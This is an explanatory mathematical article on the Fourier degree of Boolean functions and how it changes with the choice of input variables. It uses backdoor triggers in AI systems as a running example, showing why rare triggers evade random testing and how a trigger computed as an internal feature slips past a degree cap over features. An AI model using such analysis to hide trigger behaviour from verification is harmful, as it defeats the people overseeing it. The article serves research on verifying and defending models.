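# Fourier degree over raw inputs and over learned features

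## What is the Fourier degree of a function?

The Fourier degree of a function is the largest number of input variables multiplied together in any single term when the function is written as a sum of products. It is one measure of how complicated a function is, and it comes from the analysis of Boolean functions, a branch of theoretical computer science that studies functions of bits. A function of degree 1 is a sum of separate contributions from its inputs, while a function of high degree also depends on combinations of many inputs.

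Degree matters to AI safety because one proposal would make AI systems easier to verify by restricting them to low-degree functions. This limit could rule out behaviour that appears only when many inputs take particular values together. How much it rules out depends on what counts as an input, because the same computation can have a high degree over bits and a low degree over quantities that an earlier step computed from those bits.

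### Sums of parity functions

Take a function f of n bits, and write each bit as +1 or -1 instead of 0 or 1, usually with 0 becoming +1 and 1 becoming -1. For any set S of these bits, the parity function on S is the product of the bits in S. It equals +1 if an even number of them are -1, and -1 if an odd number are. Flipping any one bit in S reverses its sign, and bits outside S don't affect it. There are 2^n ways to choose S, so there are 2^n parity functions, including the one for the empty set, which always equals +1.

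Every function from n bits to the real numbers can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of parity functions. O'Donnell (2021) proves this basic theorem in the first chapter of *Analysis of Boolean Functions*. The sum is the function's Fourier expansion, and the weight on each parity function is a Fourier coefficient.

An expansion exists because f can be built from products that each equal 1 on one input pattern and 0 on all others. The product for a pattern has one factor for each bit, which is (1 + xi)/2 if the pattern has +1 in position i and (1 - xi)/2 if it has -1. Multiplying each product by the value of f on its pattern and adding the results gives f. Expanding the brackets leaves only products of distinct bits, which are parity functions. The expansion is unique because the functions on n bits form a vector space of dimension 2^n and the 2^n parity functions span it, so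 they are a basis.

One of O'Donnell's running examples is the majority function on three bits, which outputs whichever value occurs more often. Its expansion is

x1/2 + x2/2 + x3/2 - x1x2x3/2.

For the input (+1, +1, -1) this gives 1/2 + 1/2 - 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, as it should.

We can also find the coefficient for S directly, by multiplying f by the parity function on S and averaging the product over all 2^n inputs. The coefficient is therefore a correlation between f and that parity function. If f outputs only +1 and -1, the coefficient equals the fraction of inputs on which the two functions agree minus the fraction on which they disagree.

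### Degree and weight

The degree of f is the size of the largest set S whose coefficient is not zero. A constant has degree 0 and a single bit has degree 1. Majority on three bits has degree 3, because of its last term.

A function's degree can be smaller than the number of variables it depends on. *Spectral Concentration and Learning* (Bun, 2022) gives the example of the sum x1 + x2 + ... + xn, which depends on all n variables but has degree 1. A less obvious example is the selector, which outputs x3 if x1 is +1 and x2 if x1 is -1. Its expansion is (x2 + x3 - x1x2 + x1x3)/2, so it depends on three bits but has degree 2. On any input, we can compute the selector by reading only two bits, x1 and the bit that x1 selects. More generally, if a procedure reads bits one at a time, chooses each bit based on those it has already read, and always answers after reading at most d bits, then the function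 it computes has degree at most d.

A function has degree at most k exactly when it is a weighted sum of functions that each depend on at most k bits. Low-degree functions are simple in this sense, and they also need few coefficients. A general function of 100 bits has 2^100 coefficients, about 10^30, whereas a function of degree 3 on the same bits has at most 166,751 nonzero ones.

The square of a coefficient is the weight of f on that set, and it measures how much the term contributes on average. By Parseval's theorem, the weights add up to the average of f² over all inputs, so a function that outputs only +1 and -1 has total weight 1. Degree depends only on which coefficients are nonzero, so a coefficient of one in a billion raises the degree as much as a coefficient of 1.

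### Two functions on three bits

The parity of three bits is x1x2x3. This product is already its Fourier expansion, with a single term whose coefficient is 1, so the function has degree 3. It equals +1 on four of the eight inputs and -1 on the other four.

Now take the function that equals 1 when all three bits are +1, and 0 otherwise. As a product it is

(1 + x1)(1 + x2)(1 + x3)/8,

and multiplying out gives

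(1 + x1 + x2 + x3 + x1x2 + x1x3 + x2x3 + x1x2x3)/8.

All eight possible terms appear, each with coefficient 1/8. The averaging rule gives the same answer, because the function is nonzero on only one input and every parity function equals +1 there. Matching a different pattern, such as (-1, +1, +1), would make some coefficients negative but wouldn't change their sizes. The degree is again 3, the maximum, even though this function is true on only one of the eight inputs.

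| Size of term | Weight in the parity of three bits | Weight in "all three bits are +1" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant) | 0 | 1/64 |
| 1 | 0 | 3/64 |
| 2 | 0 | 3/64 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/64 |
| Total | 1 | 1/8 |

Two functions can have the same degree and behave quite differently when tested on random inputs, and the difference grows with the number of bits. The parity of n bits and the function that checks whether n bits are all +1 both have degree n. Parity is true on half of all inputs for every n, while the all +1 check is true on one input in 2^n. The check has 2^n Fourier coefficients, each of size 2^-n.

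### Spectral concentration

A second measure of simplicity accounts for the size of the terms. A function is spectrally concentrated on low degrees if nearly all of its weight is on low-degree terms. In the standard definition, f is ε-concentrated on degree up to k if the weights of all terms of degree above k add up to at most ε. Bun shows that this holds exactly when some function of degree at most k approximates f with a mean squared error of at most ε. Deleting every term of f above degree k gives the best such approximation.

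This is a much weaker property than low degree. For example, the function that checks whether 20 bits are all +1 has degree 20, but its total weight is only 2^-20, a little under one in a million. The constant 0, which has degree 0, therefore approximates it almost perfectly on average. The parity of 20 bits also has degree 20, but all of its weight is at that degree, so every function of lower degree is uncorrelated with it.

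Definitions of concentration also differ. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, 2026) measures the weight at high degrees as a share of the function's total weight, whereas O'Donnell compares it with a fixed threshold. The two definitions agree for functions with outputs +1 and -1, because their total weight is 1. They disagree for the 20-bit check with outputs 0 and 1. Its coefficients are all the same size, so more than half of its weight lies at degree 10 or above, but the absolute amount is negligible. Recoding the outputs as +1 and -1 leaves the degree at 20 but puts nearly all the weight on the constant term, so the function counts as concentrated under both definitions.

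Weights also depend on the assumption that all 2^n inputs are equally likely, but the degree does not, because the expansion equals the function on every input, however rare.

### Rare triggers

The function that checks for an exact pattern is the simplest model of a trigger, which is a problem in verifying AI systems. A trigger is an input condition, usually rare, that switches on behaviour absent from all other inputs. Suppose an AI system behaves well except when k particular bits take k particular values. If the inputs are random, the trigger fires on a fraction 2^-k of them. With k = 30 that is about one in a billion, and a million random tests have less than one chance in a thousand of hitting it. Someone who knows the pattern can produce it at the first attempt. The function that detects the trigger is a product of k factors like those above, so its degree is k, and capping the degree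 below k looks like a way to exclude the trigger without finding it. A theorem supports this hope: a function of degree at most d that is not zero everywhere is nonzero on at least a fraction 2^-d of inputs.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) shows, using a cryptographic tool, that no efficient defender can reliably detect triggers if the model may be any circuit of reasonable size. More thorough testing is therefore not a general solution for unrestricted models, which is why there is interest in restricting what the model can compute.

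A cap on degree, however, excludes the parity of 30 bits as well as the 30-bit trigger, even though parity affects the output often enough for a handful of random tests to reveal it. Another option is to restrict the size of the coefficients instead. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) gives a method for removing hidden behaviour that works when the inputs are uniformly random, the suspect model is already accurate on most of them, and the correct labels are close to a Fourier-heavy function. A function is Fourier-heavy if its nonzero coefficients all have at least some stated size, whatever their degree. Parity meets this condition because its only nonzero coefficient is 1. The 30-bit trigger has coefficients of about one in a billion, so it fails the condition for any threshold of practical size.

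### Tokens, embeddings and internal features

The theory assumes that the variables are a given set of bits. In a language model, there are several candidates for these variables, at successive stages of the computation.

A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of a word, from a fixed vocabulary. Tokens are the model's raw inputs, the variables it has before any processing. The model first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. Tokens with related uses can have similar embeddings. The model then passes the embeddings through many layers of computation. An internal feature is a quantity that one layer computes and later layers use, such as a number that is large if the text is in French and small otherwise.

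Degree means something different at each of these stages. Over tokens, it concerns how many positions in the text the model combines. Over embeddings, the variables are the individual numbers in the lists, and a single token supplies hundreds or thousands of them. Over internal features, the variables are what the earlier layers have computed, and the degree describes only the part of the model after those layers.

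None of these variables is naturally a bit, so the definitions above need adapting. A token can take as many values as the vocabulary has entries. Embeddings and most internal features are real numbers, for which Haris and colleagues replace the parity functions with Hermite polynomials, which serve the same purpose when the inputs follow a bell curve. Their work mixes the two kinds of variable. They measure influence token by token in texts of 256 tokens, while their theorems concern sequences in which each position holds a list of real numbers.

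For the 30-bit trigger, the choice of variables determines whether a cap on degree excludes the detector. Suppose an early layer checks the 30 bits and stores the result in one internal feature. The detector has degree 30 over the bits but degree 1 over that feature, so a cap on degree over features would allow it.

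## How can a function have degree n over bits and degree 1 over a feature?

A function's degree can change when we describe the same input with different variables, even if the new variables carry the same information.

### Running products

Replace the bits x1, x2, ..., xn, each +1 or -1, with their running products:

y1 = x1, y2 = x1x2, y3 = x1x2x3, and so on up to yn = x1x2...xn.

A device that reads the bits one at a time and tracks the parity so far computes these quantities. Each is again +1 or -1, and the recoding is reversible. The first bit is y1, and every later bit is the product of two neighbouring y's, such as x2 = y1y2 and x3 = y2y3, because the factors they share appear twice and cancel.

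The parity of all n bits is now the single variable yn, so its degree has fallen from n to 1. The parity of the second, fourth and sixth bits becomes

x2x4x6 = (y1y2)(y3y4)(y5y6) = y1y2y3y4y5y6,

where nothing cancels, so its degree has risen from 3 to 6. Over the running products, the number of bits in a parity function matters less than how they are spaced. The product x3x4x5x6 shrinks to y2y6, because the inner variables cancel. Each unbroken run of bits contributes two y's, or one if the run starts at x1.

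With three bits we can list every parity function except the constant.

| Over the bits | Degree | Over the running products | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | y1 | 1 |
| x2 | 1 | y1y2 | 2 |
| x3 | 1 | y2y3 | 2 |
| x1x2 | 2 | y2 | 1 |
| x1x3 | 2 | y1y2y3 | 3 |
| x2x3 | 2 | y1y3 | 2 |
| x1x2x3 | 3 | y3 | 1 |

Both descriptions have three parity functions of degree 1, three of degree 2 and one of degree 3. The recoding only changes which parity function has which degree, and each term keeps its coefficient. This can reverse which of two functions has the lower degree. Majority on three bits has degree 3 over the bits but degree 2 over the running products, where it becomes (y1 + y1y2 + y2y3 - y3)/2. The selector has degree 2 over the bits but degree 3 over the running products, where it becomes (y1y2 + y2y3 - y2 + y1y2y3)/2.

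This recoding does not lower the degree of some functions. One example is the function that checks whether all the bits are +1. All the bits are +1 exactly when all the running products are +1, so the function has the same form over the running products and still has degree n.

### A function as its own feature

The running products are an example of a feature map, a function that turns raw inputs into features. A later stage, called the head, computes the output from these features. Degree over features means the degree of the head, with the features treated as its input variables.

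If any function of the raw inputs can be a feature, we can choose the function we want to compute as the feature. The head then only has to copy that feature to the output, so it has degree 1. This works for every function, including parity and the 30-bit trigger detector. We therefore can't infer anything about a model's behaviour from its low degree over features unless something limits the features.

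Minsky and Papert made this argument in *Perceptrons* (1969). They considered computations in two stages, where the first evaluates a set of partial functions and the second combines the results. If we place no restrictions on the stages, they wrote, "we do not get a theory". One of the partial functions could be the whole computation, and the second stage could pass on its result.

The argument doesn't apply to a feature map fixed in advance. The functions of degree at most 1 over 30 bits form a space of 31 dimensions, as do those over the 30 running products, whereas the space of all functions on those bits has about a billion dimensions. A cap at degree 1 is therefore equally strict in both cases, although only the running products allow parity. The cap stops being a meaningful restriction when a designer or a training process can choose the features to suit the function.

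When features are redundant, a function's degree over them depends on which head the model uses, not just on the function. Suppose the features are the n bits and their parity, z. One head for parity outputs z and has degree 1, while another multiplies the n bits and has degree n. Both are correct because they agree on every combination of feature values that can occur.

### The composition bound

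The degrees of the two stages do limit the degree of the whole function. If the head has degree k and no feature has degree above m over the raw inputs, then

degree over raw inputs ≤ k × m.

The head can be written as a sum of terms that each multiply at most k features, and each feature as a sum of products of at most m bits. Substituting the features into the head and multiplying out gives products of at most k × m bits. If a bit appears twice in a product, the two copies cancel, which can only lower the degree.

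Two simple stages can produce a function of the highest possible degree, such as the parity of 16 bits. The bits are split into four blocks of four, and the features are the block parities, b1 = x1x2x3x4 and so on. The head is their product, b1b2b3b4. Each feature has degree 4 over the bits and the head has degree 4 over the features, so the composition has degree at most 4 × 4 = 16, which is the degree of the parity.

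With more stages, each one can be simpler. We can multiply the 16 bits in pairs to get eight products, multiply those in pairs to get four, and continue until one is left. This takes four stages, each with outputs of degree at most 2, and the bound is again 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. Five such stages, with AND instead of multiplication, can detect a 30-bit trigger.

The bound can also be far too high. The head that computes x2x4x6 from the running products has degree 6 and reads features of degrees 1 to 6, so the bound is 36, although the function has degree 3. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) derive a sharper bound in one of their proofs in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*. They add up the degrees of the features in each term of the head and take the largest total. Here that gives 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21, which is still much too high because it ignores cancellation.

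To cap the degree over raw inputs this way, we have to limit both the head's degree over the features and the features' degree over the raw inputs. When a function is its own feature, the head has degree 1 and the feature has the function's full degree.

### The cost of computing the features

Zhang and colleagues study when a neural network that learns prediction tasks will recover the hidden variables behind its data. In their model, a reversible function maps d hidden bits to each data point. They justify using bits by pointing out that computers store all data and network variables with finite precision.

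Ordinary degree can't be used to compare different computations of the same function, because it depends only on the function that results. The realization degree allows this comparison by adding up the degrees of all the stages in a computation. If a stage has several outputs, its degree is the sum of their degrees.

Computing the 16-bit parity directly in one stage has a total degree of 16. With four block features, the total is 20, because each feature has degree 4 and so does the head. Multiplying in pairs gives 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 30, even though no single output has degree above 2 over its own inputs. Using the parity as its own feature gives 17, because the feature has degree 16 and the head that copies it has degree 1. None of these ways of using features brings the total degree below that of the direct computation.

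Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any single task, the lowest realization degree of a direct computation is never higher than that of a computation through features. Their proof uses the sharper composition bound, by which the degree of the whole function is at most the total degree of all the features. The realization degree of a computation through features includes both that total and the head's contribution.

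Features become worthwhile when several tasks share them. Suppose a model has to compute b1b2 as well as the full parity. If it computes both directly from the bits, the degrees add up to 8 + 16 = 24. If both tasks share the block features, the degrees add up to 16 for the features, 2 for one head and 4 for the other, or 22 in all. If the model has to compute all 15 products of the four blocks, the sum is 128 for direct computation and 48 with shared features.

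Realization degree measures the amount of computation, so it can be large even when the computation is simple. A stage that copies 1,000 bits unchanged has a realization degree of 1,000, although each output has degree 1. To limit the degree of the final function, we still need the composition bound, in which the degrees multiply.

Zhang and colleagues also define a conditional degree, which measures how much a feature map simplifies a task. It is the lowest degree at which the task can be computed from the raw inputs, minus the degree of the head that computes it from the features. The conditional degree of the 16-bit parity on the block features is 16 - 4 = 12. On the running products, the parity of n bits has conditional degree n - 1, and x2x4x6 has conditional degree 3 - 6 = -3, where the negative value means that the features make the task harder.

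Zhang and colleagues give an example from image recognition. A representation of what a picture shows makes it easier to answer questions about the objects in it, but may make it harder to predict the brightness of a single pixel.

If several heads compute the same task from the same features, the definition uses the one with the highest degree. It therefore counts only the reduction in degree that every correct head achieves. The definition also leaves out how hard the features are to compute, so a 30-bit trigger detector that serves as its own feature has a conditional degree of 29.

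### Why no recoding is simpler on average

On three bits, the running products lowered the degree of some parity functions and raised that of others, but the number of functions at each degree stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this, which they call a representational no free lunch theorem. The name refers to Wolpert's 1996 theorem that all learning methods perform equally well on average over a uniform distribution of problems.

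The theorem concerns representations that encode the d hidden bits as d new bits without losing information. The tasks are independent, uniformly random functions of the hidden bits. Each representation's score is the realization degree of a system that computes all the tasks from it, divided by the number of tasks. As the number of tasks grows, the difference between any two representations' scores goes to zero.

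The proof has two steps. The first bounds the total degree of the feature map, which is counted only once however many tasks there are. Zhang and colleagues show that each of the d features needs a degree of at most d, so the total is at most d². Divided by the number of tasks, this total approaches zero as the number of tasks grows.

A reversible recoding doesn't change the average degree of the heads. It matches the functions of the old variables one-to-one with the functions of the new ones. Across all possible tasks, the heads we need are therefore still all possible functions, in a different order. For this step, Zhang and colleagues treat the set of functions as finite, which is true of functions that a computer stores with limited precision.

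We can check this by hand for two bits. There are 16 functions with outputs +1 or -1. Two are constant, four have degree 1 (x1, x2 and their negatives) and ten have degree 2, so the average degree is 24/16 = 1.5. If we switch to y1 = x1 and y2 = x1x2, the functions x2 and -x2 rise to degree 2, x1x2 and -x1x2 fall to degree 1, and the other twelve keep their degree, so the average is still 1.5.

A cap on degree therefore allows the same number of functions over every such representation. In the two-bit example, a cap at degree 1 allows six functions either way, but they include x2 and its negative over the raw bits, and x1x2 and its negative over the features. So we have to know the features to know which behaviour a cap excludes.

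The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that all tasks are equally likely. A function with outputs +1 and -1 has degree below d only if it agrees with the parity of all d bits on exactly half of the inputs. Six of the 16 functions on two bits meet this condition, but on 20 bits fewer than one in a thousand do. A task drawn uniformly from all functions on 20 bits is a table of about a million random entries. It almost certainly has degree 20 over the original bits, and also over any recoding chosen beforehand. Almost all the functions in the theorem's average therefore have no practical use.

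The result can be quite different for a narrower set of tasks. If the tasks are to compute the n running products, the average degree is (n + 1)/2 over the bits and 1 over the running products. If the tasks are to output the individual bits, the average degree is 1 over the bits and almost 2 over the running products.

Zhang and colleagues argue that real tasks are much more structured than random ones, because real data are highly compressible and simple relationships between inputs and outputs are more common than complicated ones. When tasks of low degree over the hidden variables are more likely than others, representations are no longer equally good, and another of their theorems identifies the best one.

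The theorem also excludes representations that lose information. The four block parities reduce 16 bits to four, so no head can recover x1 from them. They work well for some tasks but are useless for many others.

### Order in Perceptrons

Minsky and Papert had separated the features from the head half a century earlier. They studied perceptrons, early pattern-recognition machines that decide whether a picture, given as a set of black points on a grid, has some property. The machine evaluates partial predicates, which are yes-or-no tests of the picture. It adds up the weights of the predicates that are true and accepts the picture if the total exceeds a threshold.

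In *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, a forerunner of the book, Minsky and Papert (1967) define the order of a property as the smallest number k for which some set of these partial predicates, each depending on at most k points, can compute the property with suitable weights. Convexity, for example, has order at most 3, because the machine can check for two black points whose midpoint is white, and each check depends on three points. Connectedness has no fixed order, because the number of points that some partial predicate must depend on grows with the grid. They report in the book that this number is many hundreds on a grid of 100 by 100 points.

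Order doesn't depend on the choice of partial predicates, because the definition considers every possible set and takes the one that needs the fewest points. A property also can't get a low order by serving as its own feature. A single partial predicate that computed connectedness would have to read the whole grid, so the definition would count every point in the grid.

Parity has the highest possible order, equal to the number of points n. To prove this, Minsky and Papert first show that we need only consider partial predicates that check whether every point in some set is black. Rearranging the points doesn't change the parity, so we can average the weights over all rearrangements, which gives equal weight to all sets of the same size. The number of all-black sets of size j is a polynomial of degree j in the number of black points. If no partial predicate reads more than k points, the machine's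 total is therefore a polynomial of degree at most k in that number. The total has to cross the threshold each time we add a black point, which is n times. A polynomial of degree k can do this at most k times, so k must be at least n.

The same paper also gives a construction that makes parity simple over a different set of variables. Let t1 be 1 if at least one point is black and 0 otherwise, let t2 be 1 if at least two points are black, and so on. Each of these features has order 1, because a machine can compute it by counting black points one by one and applying a threshold. Minsky and Papert show that a weighted sum of such features can produce any function of the number of black points. For parity the sum is

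t1 - t2 + t3 - t4 + ...,

which equals 1 if the number is odd and 0 if it is even. Parity thus has order n over the points and is a plain weighted sum of n features that each have order 1. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because each of the features depends on every point.

Order can be lower than Fourier degree because a perceptron's total only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold, while a Fourier expansion must equal the function on every input. For example, a machine can detect that 30 particular points are all black by counting how many of them are black and checking whether the count reaches 30. That property has order 1, although its Fourier degree is 30. A cap on order would therefore exclude parity but allow the trigger.

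The composition bound also fails for order, which later authors call sign degree. *A note on the sign degree of formulas* (2009) gives an example from Minsky and Papert. The OR of several bits has order 1, and so does the AND. But if we take n separate groups of n² bits, compute the AND of each group, and then take the OR of the results, the resulting function has order n. We can't substitute the polynomials for the ANDs into the polynomial for the OR, because each AND polynomial is only guaranteed to be on the correct side of a threshold, and its value may differ from that of the AND.

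Minsky and Papert also prove that the conjunction of two properties of order 1 can have arbitrarily high order. Their example divides the grid into three regions of equal size, A, B and C. The property that A has more black points than C has order 1, and so does the property that B has more black points than C. The order of their conjunction grows without limit as the regions grow.

In the introduction to *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert explain how much a perceptron's abilities depend on the choice of its partial predicates. They point out that a perceptron could compute connectedness if one partial predicate could read every point, but that this would defeat the purpose of studying local evidence. They find little to say about perceptrons in general, but much more once the partial predicates are restricted, for example by limiting how many points each one reads or how far apart those points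 are.

A third family in the book, Gamba perceptrons, allows partial predicates that depend on the whole grid, as long as each has order 1. For the test with three regions, such a machine needs only two partial predicates, one comparing A with C and the other comparing B with C, and it accepts the picture if both are true. So a function whose order over points has no limit can be a simple threshold function of two well-chosen features.

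They also argue that learning by adjusting the weights can work well when the partial functions are "reasonably matched to the task", as in Arthur Samuel's checkers program. They expect little from giving a high-order problem to a machine whose partial functions weren't chosen for that problem.

Minsky and Papert thus treated the dependence on features as a reason to restrict them. Their order counts grid points rather than treating each partial predicate as a single variable, so it doesn't measure a function's complexity over a given set of features. Conditional degree measures this by comparing the head's degree with that of a direct computation.

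## Which changes of input description alter the degree?

Recoding bits as running products changes the degree of many functions but does not change the size of any coefficient. Other changes of description preserve more properties or fewer, and the table sorts the reversible ones by what they preserve.

| Change of description | What it keeps | What it can change | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering or negating bits | Degree, and the number and sizes of the coefficients | Signs, and which bits a term contains | Each parity function becomes a parity function on equally many bits, perhaps with its sign reversed |
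| Invertible linear map over the real numbers | Polynomial degree | Number and sizes of the coefficients | Replacing variables with weighted sums can't raise a polynomial's degree, and neither can reversing the replacement |
| Invertible XOR map | Number and sizes of the coefficients | Degree | Each parity function becomes a parity function, often on a different number of bits |
| Arbitrary reversible recoding of bits | How many inputs give each output | Degree, and the number and sizes of the coefficients | A parity function can become a sum of several parity functions |

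### Linear, XOR and arbitrary recodings

Reordering and negation are the only reversible recodings of bits in which every new bit has degree 1 over the old ones. Flipping one bit changes an output of +1 or -1 by either 0 or 2, so in a function of degree 1 each bit's coefficient must be 0, 1 or -1. The squares of the coefficients add up to 1, so each new bit depends on only one old bit.

A linear map over the real numbers replaces the variables with weighted sums, such as u = (x1 + x2)/2 and v = (x1 - x2)/2. Each of these sums can be -1, 0 or 1, so the new variables aren't bits and parity functions don't apply to them. We can still use polynomial degree, the lowest degree of any polynomial that equals the function on every input. Over bits this is the Fourier degree, because x² = 1 lets us replace squares with 1. The product x1x2 becomes u² - v², which still has degree 2. It also equals 2u²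 - 1, so the number of nonconstant terms is no longer fixed.

In an XOR map, each new bit is the parity of some set of old bits. According to *A Generalization of a Theorem of Rothschild and van Lint* (2021), an invertible XOR map moves each Fourier coefficient to a different set without changing its value. If the map also negates some of the bits, only the signs of the coefficients change.

According to *Fourier Sparsity of GF(2) Polynomials* (2015), XOR maps also preserve a different kind of degree, which is the size of the largest AND when the function is written as an XOR of ANDs of 0/1 bits. By this measure, every parity function has degree 1 and the 30-bit trigger detector has degree 30, whichever XOR map we apply. Unlike a cap on Fourier degree, a cap on this degree would therefore separate parity from the trigger.

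An XOR map can change the degree of individual functions without changing which functions a particular degree cap allows. Zhang and colleagues give the example y1 = x1, y2 = x1x2, y3 = x1x3. The bit x2 rises to degree 2 and the product x1x2 falls to degree 1, but no function moves between degree 2 and degree 3. A cap at degree 2 therefore allows the same functions over both sets of bits, while a cap at degree 1 doesn't. They expect such cases to be rare when there are many variables.

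Arbitrary recodings can also split a coefficient into several. Keep x1 and x2, and let z be x3 with its sign reversed whenever x1 and x2 are both -1. Applying the same rule to z restores x3, so the recoding is reversible. Over the new bits,

x3 = (z + x1z + x2z - x1x2z)/2.

A function with a single coefficient of size 1 and degree 1 now has four coefficients of size 1/2 and degree 3.

A reversible recoding of the input bits into equally many bits can't give a rare trigger detector low degree. The recoding matches old inputs to new ones one-to-one, so a detector that fires on a fraction 2^-30 of the inputs still fires on that fraction afterwards, and a function that is nonzero so rarely must have degree at least 30. None of the new bits can store the detector's result, because each must be +1 on exactly half of the inputs. To reach degree 1, a model needs to store the result as an extra feature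 or discard information.

### Describing a token

Language models use descriptions that don't fit this pattern. Suppose a vocabulary has 65,536 (2^16) tokens. If we write each token's number in 16 bits, the test "this token is X" depends on all 16 bits and has degree 16. A one-hot code instead has one variable per token, set to 1 for the token that is present and 0 for the rest, so the same test is a single variable and has degree 1.

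The one-hot code avoids the lower bound for triggers because only 65,536 of its 2^65,536 possible patterns represent a token. Such redundancy can lower the degree a great deal but can't raise it above 16. Zhang and colleagues prove that if only 2^d inputs can occur, every yes-or-no function of them has degree at most d over any bit code, however long. Any 17 bits of a token's code have 2^17 possible patterns, but there are only 2^16 tokens, so at least one pattern never occurs. The product that detects this pattern is always zero, so we can replace its degree-17 term with terms of lower degree.

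The interaction order measures how many positions in the text a function combines, which neither code captures. It extends Fourier degree to inputs with any finite number of values. Its usual definition uses the Efron-Stein decomposition, which *Sharp Thresholds for Monotone Non Boolean Functions and Social Choice Theory* (2010) sets out for independent inputs. The decomposition writes a function as a sum with one term for each set S of positions. The term for S depends only on the positions in S. If we fix the values at any set of positions that doesn't contain all of S, the term averages to zero over the remaining positions.

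For a function f of two tokens, the term for both positions is

f - (average of f given the first token) - (average of f given the second token) + (overall average of f).

The interaction order is the size of the largest set whose term isn't zero, or equivalently, the smallest d for which f is a sum of functions that each depend on at most d positions. *On Approximability of Satisfiable k-CSPs* (2024) defines functions of degree d as sums of this kind. When every input is a bit, the term for S is the parity function on S times its coefficient, so interaction order and Fourier degree are equal.

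When all tokens are equally likely, the test for whether the second token repeats the first has interaction order 2. Knowing one token doesn't change the chance of a repeat, so neither position has a term of its own, and all of the variation is in the term for the pair. Any function of a single token has interaction order 1, whether it tests for one particular token or looks up each token in an arbitrary list.

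We could expand these terms further by choosing a basis for the functions of one token. The coefficients would then depend on the basis, but the degree wouldn't, as *Noise Correlation Bounds for Uniform Low Degree Functions* (2009) explains.

If each token is instead described by a generic embedding of 512 numbers, every function of a single token has degree at most 2. Generic means that the embeddings satisfy no special algebraic relations, which is almost certain for vectors drawn at random from a continuous distribution. A quadratic in 512 variables has 131,841 coefficients: one constant, 512 for single variables, 512 for squares and 130,816 for products of two different variables. Matching the function's value at every token imposes only 65,536 linear equations on these coefficients, one per token, and these equations have a solution when the embeddings are generic.

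A function of degree 1 can't compute the test "this token is X" exactly. It has 513 coefficients, and if it is zero at the embeddings of all the other tokens, it must be zero everywhere. If the embeddings all have the same norm, however, we can detect X by applying a threshold to a function of degree 1, because the dot product of a token's embedding with X's embedding is largest when the token is X.

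We can also construct by hand a 512-dimensional code in which the test for X has degree 2. We split the token's 16-bit number into two halves of 8 bits and give each half a one-hot code with 256 variables. The test for X then multiplies one variable from each half. Trained embeddings are neither this tidy nor random, so the counting argument doesn't prove anything about a particular model. The quadratic it shows to exist may also need very large coefficients.

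The table compares the degree of four functions under these descriptions.

| Function | Bits of the token numbers | Interaction order | One-hot code | Generic 512-dimensional embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The token is X | 16 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The token's number is even | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The first token is X and the second is Y | 32 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| The second token repeats the first | 32 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

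The degree over bits depends on how we number the vocabulary, which is arbitrary. A test for membership in a set that contains half the tokens can have any degree from 1 to 16, depending on the numbering. The test for X has degree 16 under every numbering, by the lower bound for triggers. Renumbering does not change the interaction order.

### Inputs that are not equally likely

The usual formula for a Fourier coefficient averages over all inputs with equal weight, but real inputs are rarely uniform. *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025) treats this mismatch as the main obstacle to using Fourier analysis on real inputs. For the coefficients to remain correlations and their squares to still add up to the average of f², we have to change the basis to suit the distribution.

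For independent bits, we replace each bit x with (x - μ)/σ, where μ is its average and σ its standard deviation, and multiply the results instead of the original bits. The coefficients then depend on the distribution as well as the function, as *A Fourier View of REINFORCE* (2018) points out. *Reliability of decisions based on tests* (2020) illustrates this with the majority of three bits, which has terms for pairs of bits only when the bits are biased.

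Suppose each bit is +1 with probability 0.8, so that μ = 0.6 and σ = 0.8. Substituting x = 0.6 + 0.8φ into the expansion of the majority function gives each pair a coefficient of -0.192. The weight on the degree-3 term falls from 0.25 to about 0.07, and the weight on the constant rises from 0 to about 0.63. The degree remains 3 because the substitution only rescales and shifts each variable.

Dependent bits are harder to handle. In *Learning DNF through Generalized Fourier Representations*, Heidari and Khardon (2025) construct a basis for any distribution on bits by describing the distribution with a Bayesian network. Such a network has arrows between the variables, without loops, and gives each variable's probabilities in terms of its parents, the variables with arrows pointing to it. To get the basis function for a set of bits, Heidari and Khardon subtract from each bit in the set its average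 given its parents, divide by its standard deviation given its parents, and multiply the results. If the network has no arrows, this is the basis for independent bits.

In their basis, a function that reads only a few bits can have nonzero coefficients on sets that include other bits. Let x1 and x2 be independent fair bits, and let x3 equal x1x2 with probability 0.8 and -x1x2 otherwise. Given its parents, x3 has average 0.6x1x2 and standard deviation 0.8, so its basis function is φ3 = (x3 - 0.6x1x2)/0.8. Rearranging gives

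x3 = 0.6x1x2 + 0.8φ3.

The function that copies x3 now has a coefficient of 0.6 on the pair x1 and x2, so its degree is 2.

The same distribution can give a different answer if we choose a different network. All three bits play symmetrical roles in the distribution, so we could also draw the arrows from x2 and x3 to x1. Then x3 has no parents, and the function that copies it has a single coefficient of 1, on x3 itself. The basis depends on the network as well as the distribution, so the size of the largest set isn't a property of the function alone. The polynomial degree of x3 over the original bits is 1 with either network.

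The sizes of the coefficients also depend on the input distribution. For uniform inputs, the sizes of all the coefficients in a check for an exact pattern add up to 1. Heidari and Khardon prove that this sum also stays bounded when each bit depends directly on at most one other bit, and only moderately. Without those conditions, the sum can be exponentially large even for a check of a single bit. Whether a function is Fourier-heavy, as one defence against hidden behaviour requires, therefore also depends on the distribution.

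If some inputs never occur, even the polynomial degree can fall, because a lower-degree polynomial may match the original function on all the inputs that remain. Suppose that at most two of 20 bits are ever -1, and let k be the number of bits that are -1. The parity of the 20 bits then equals 2k² - 4k + 1, which gives 1, -1 and 1 for k = 0, 1 and 2. This polynomial has degree 2 in the bits because k is a weighted sum of them plus a constant. It no longer matches the parity if a third bit is -1, when it gives 7 instead of -1.

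### Bases that an architecture favours

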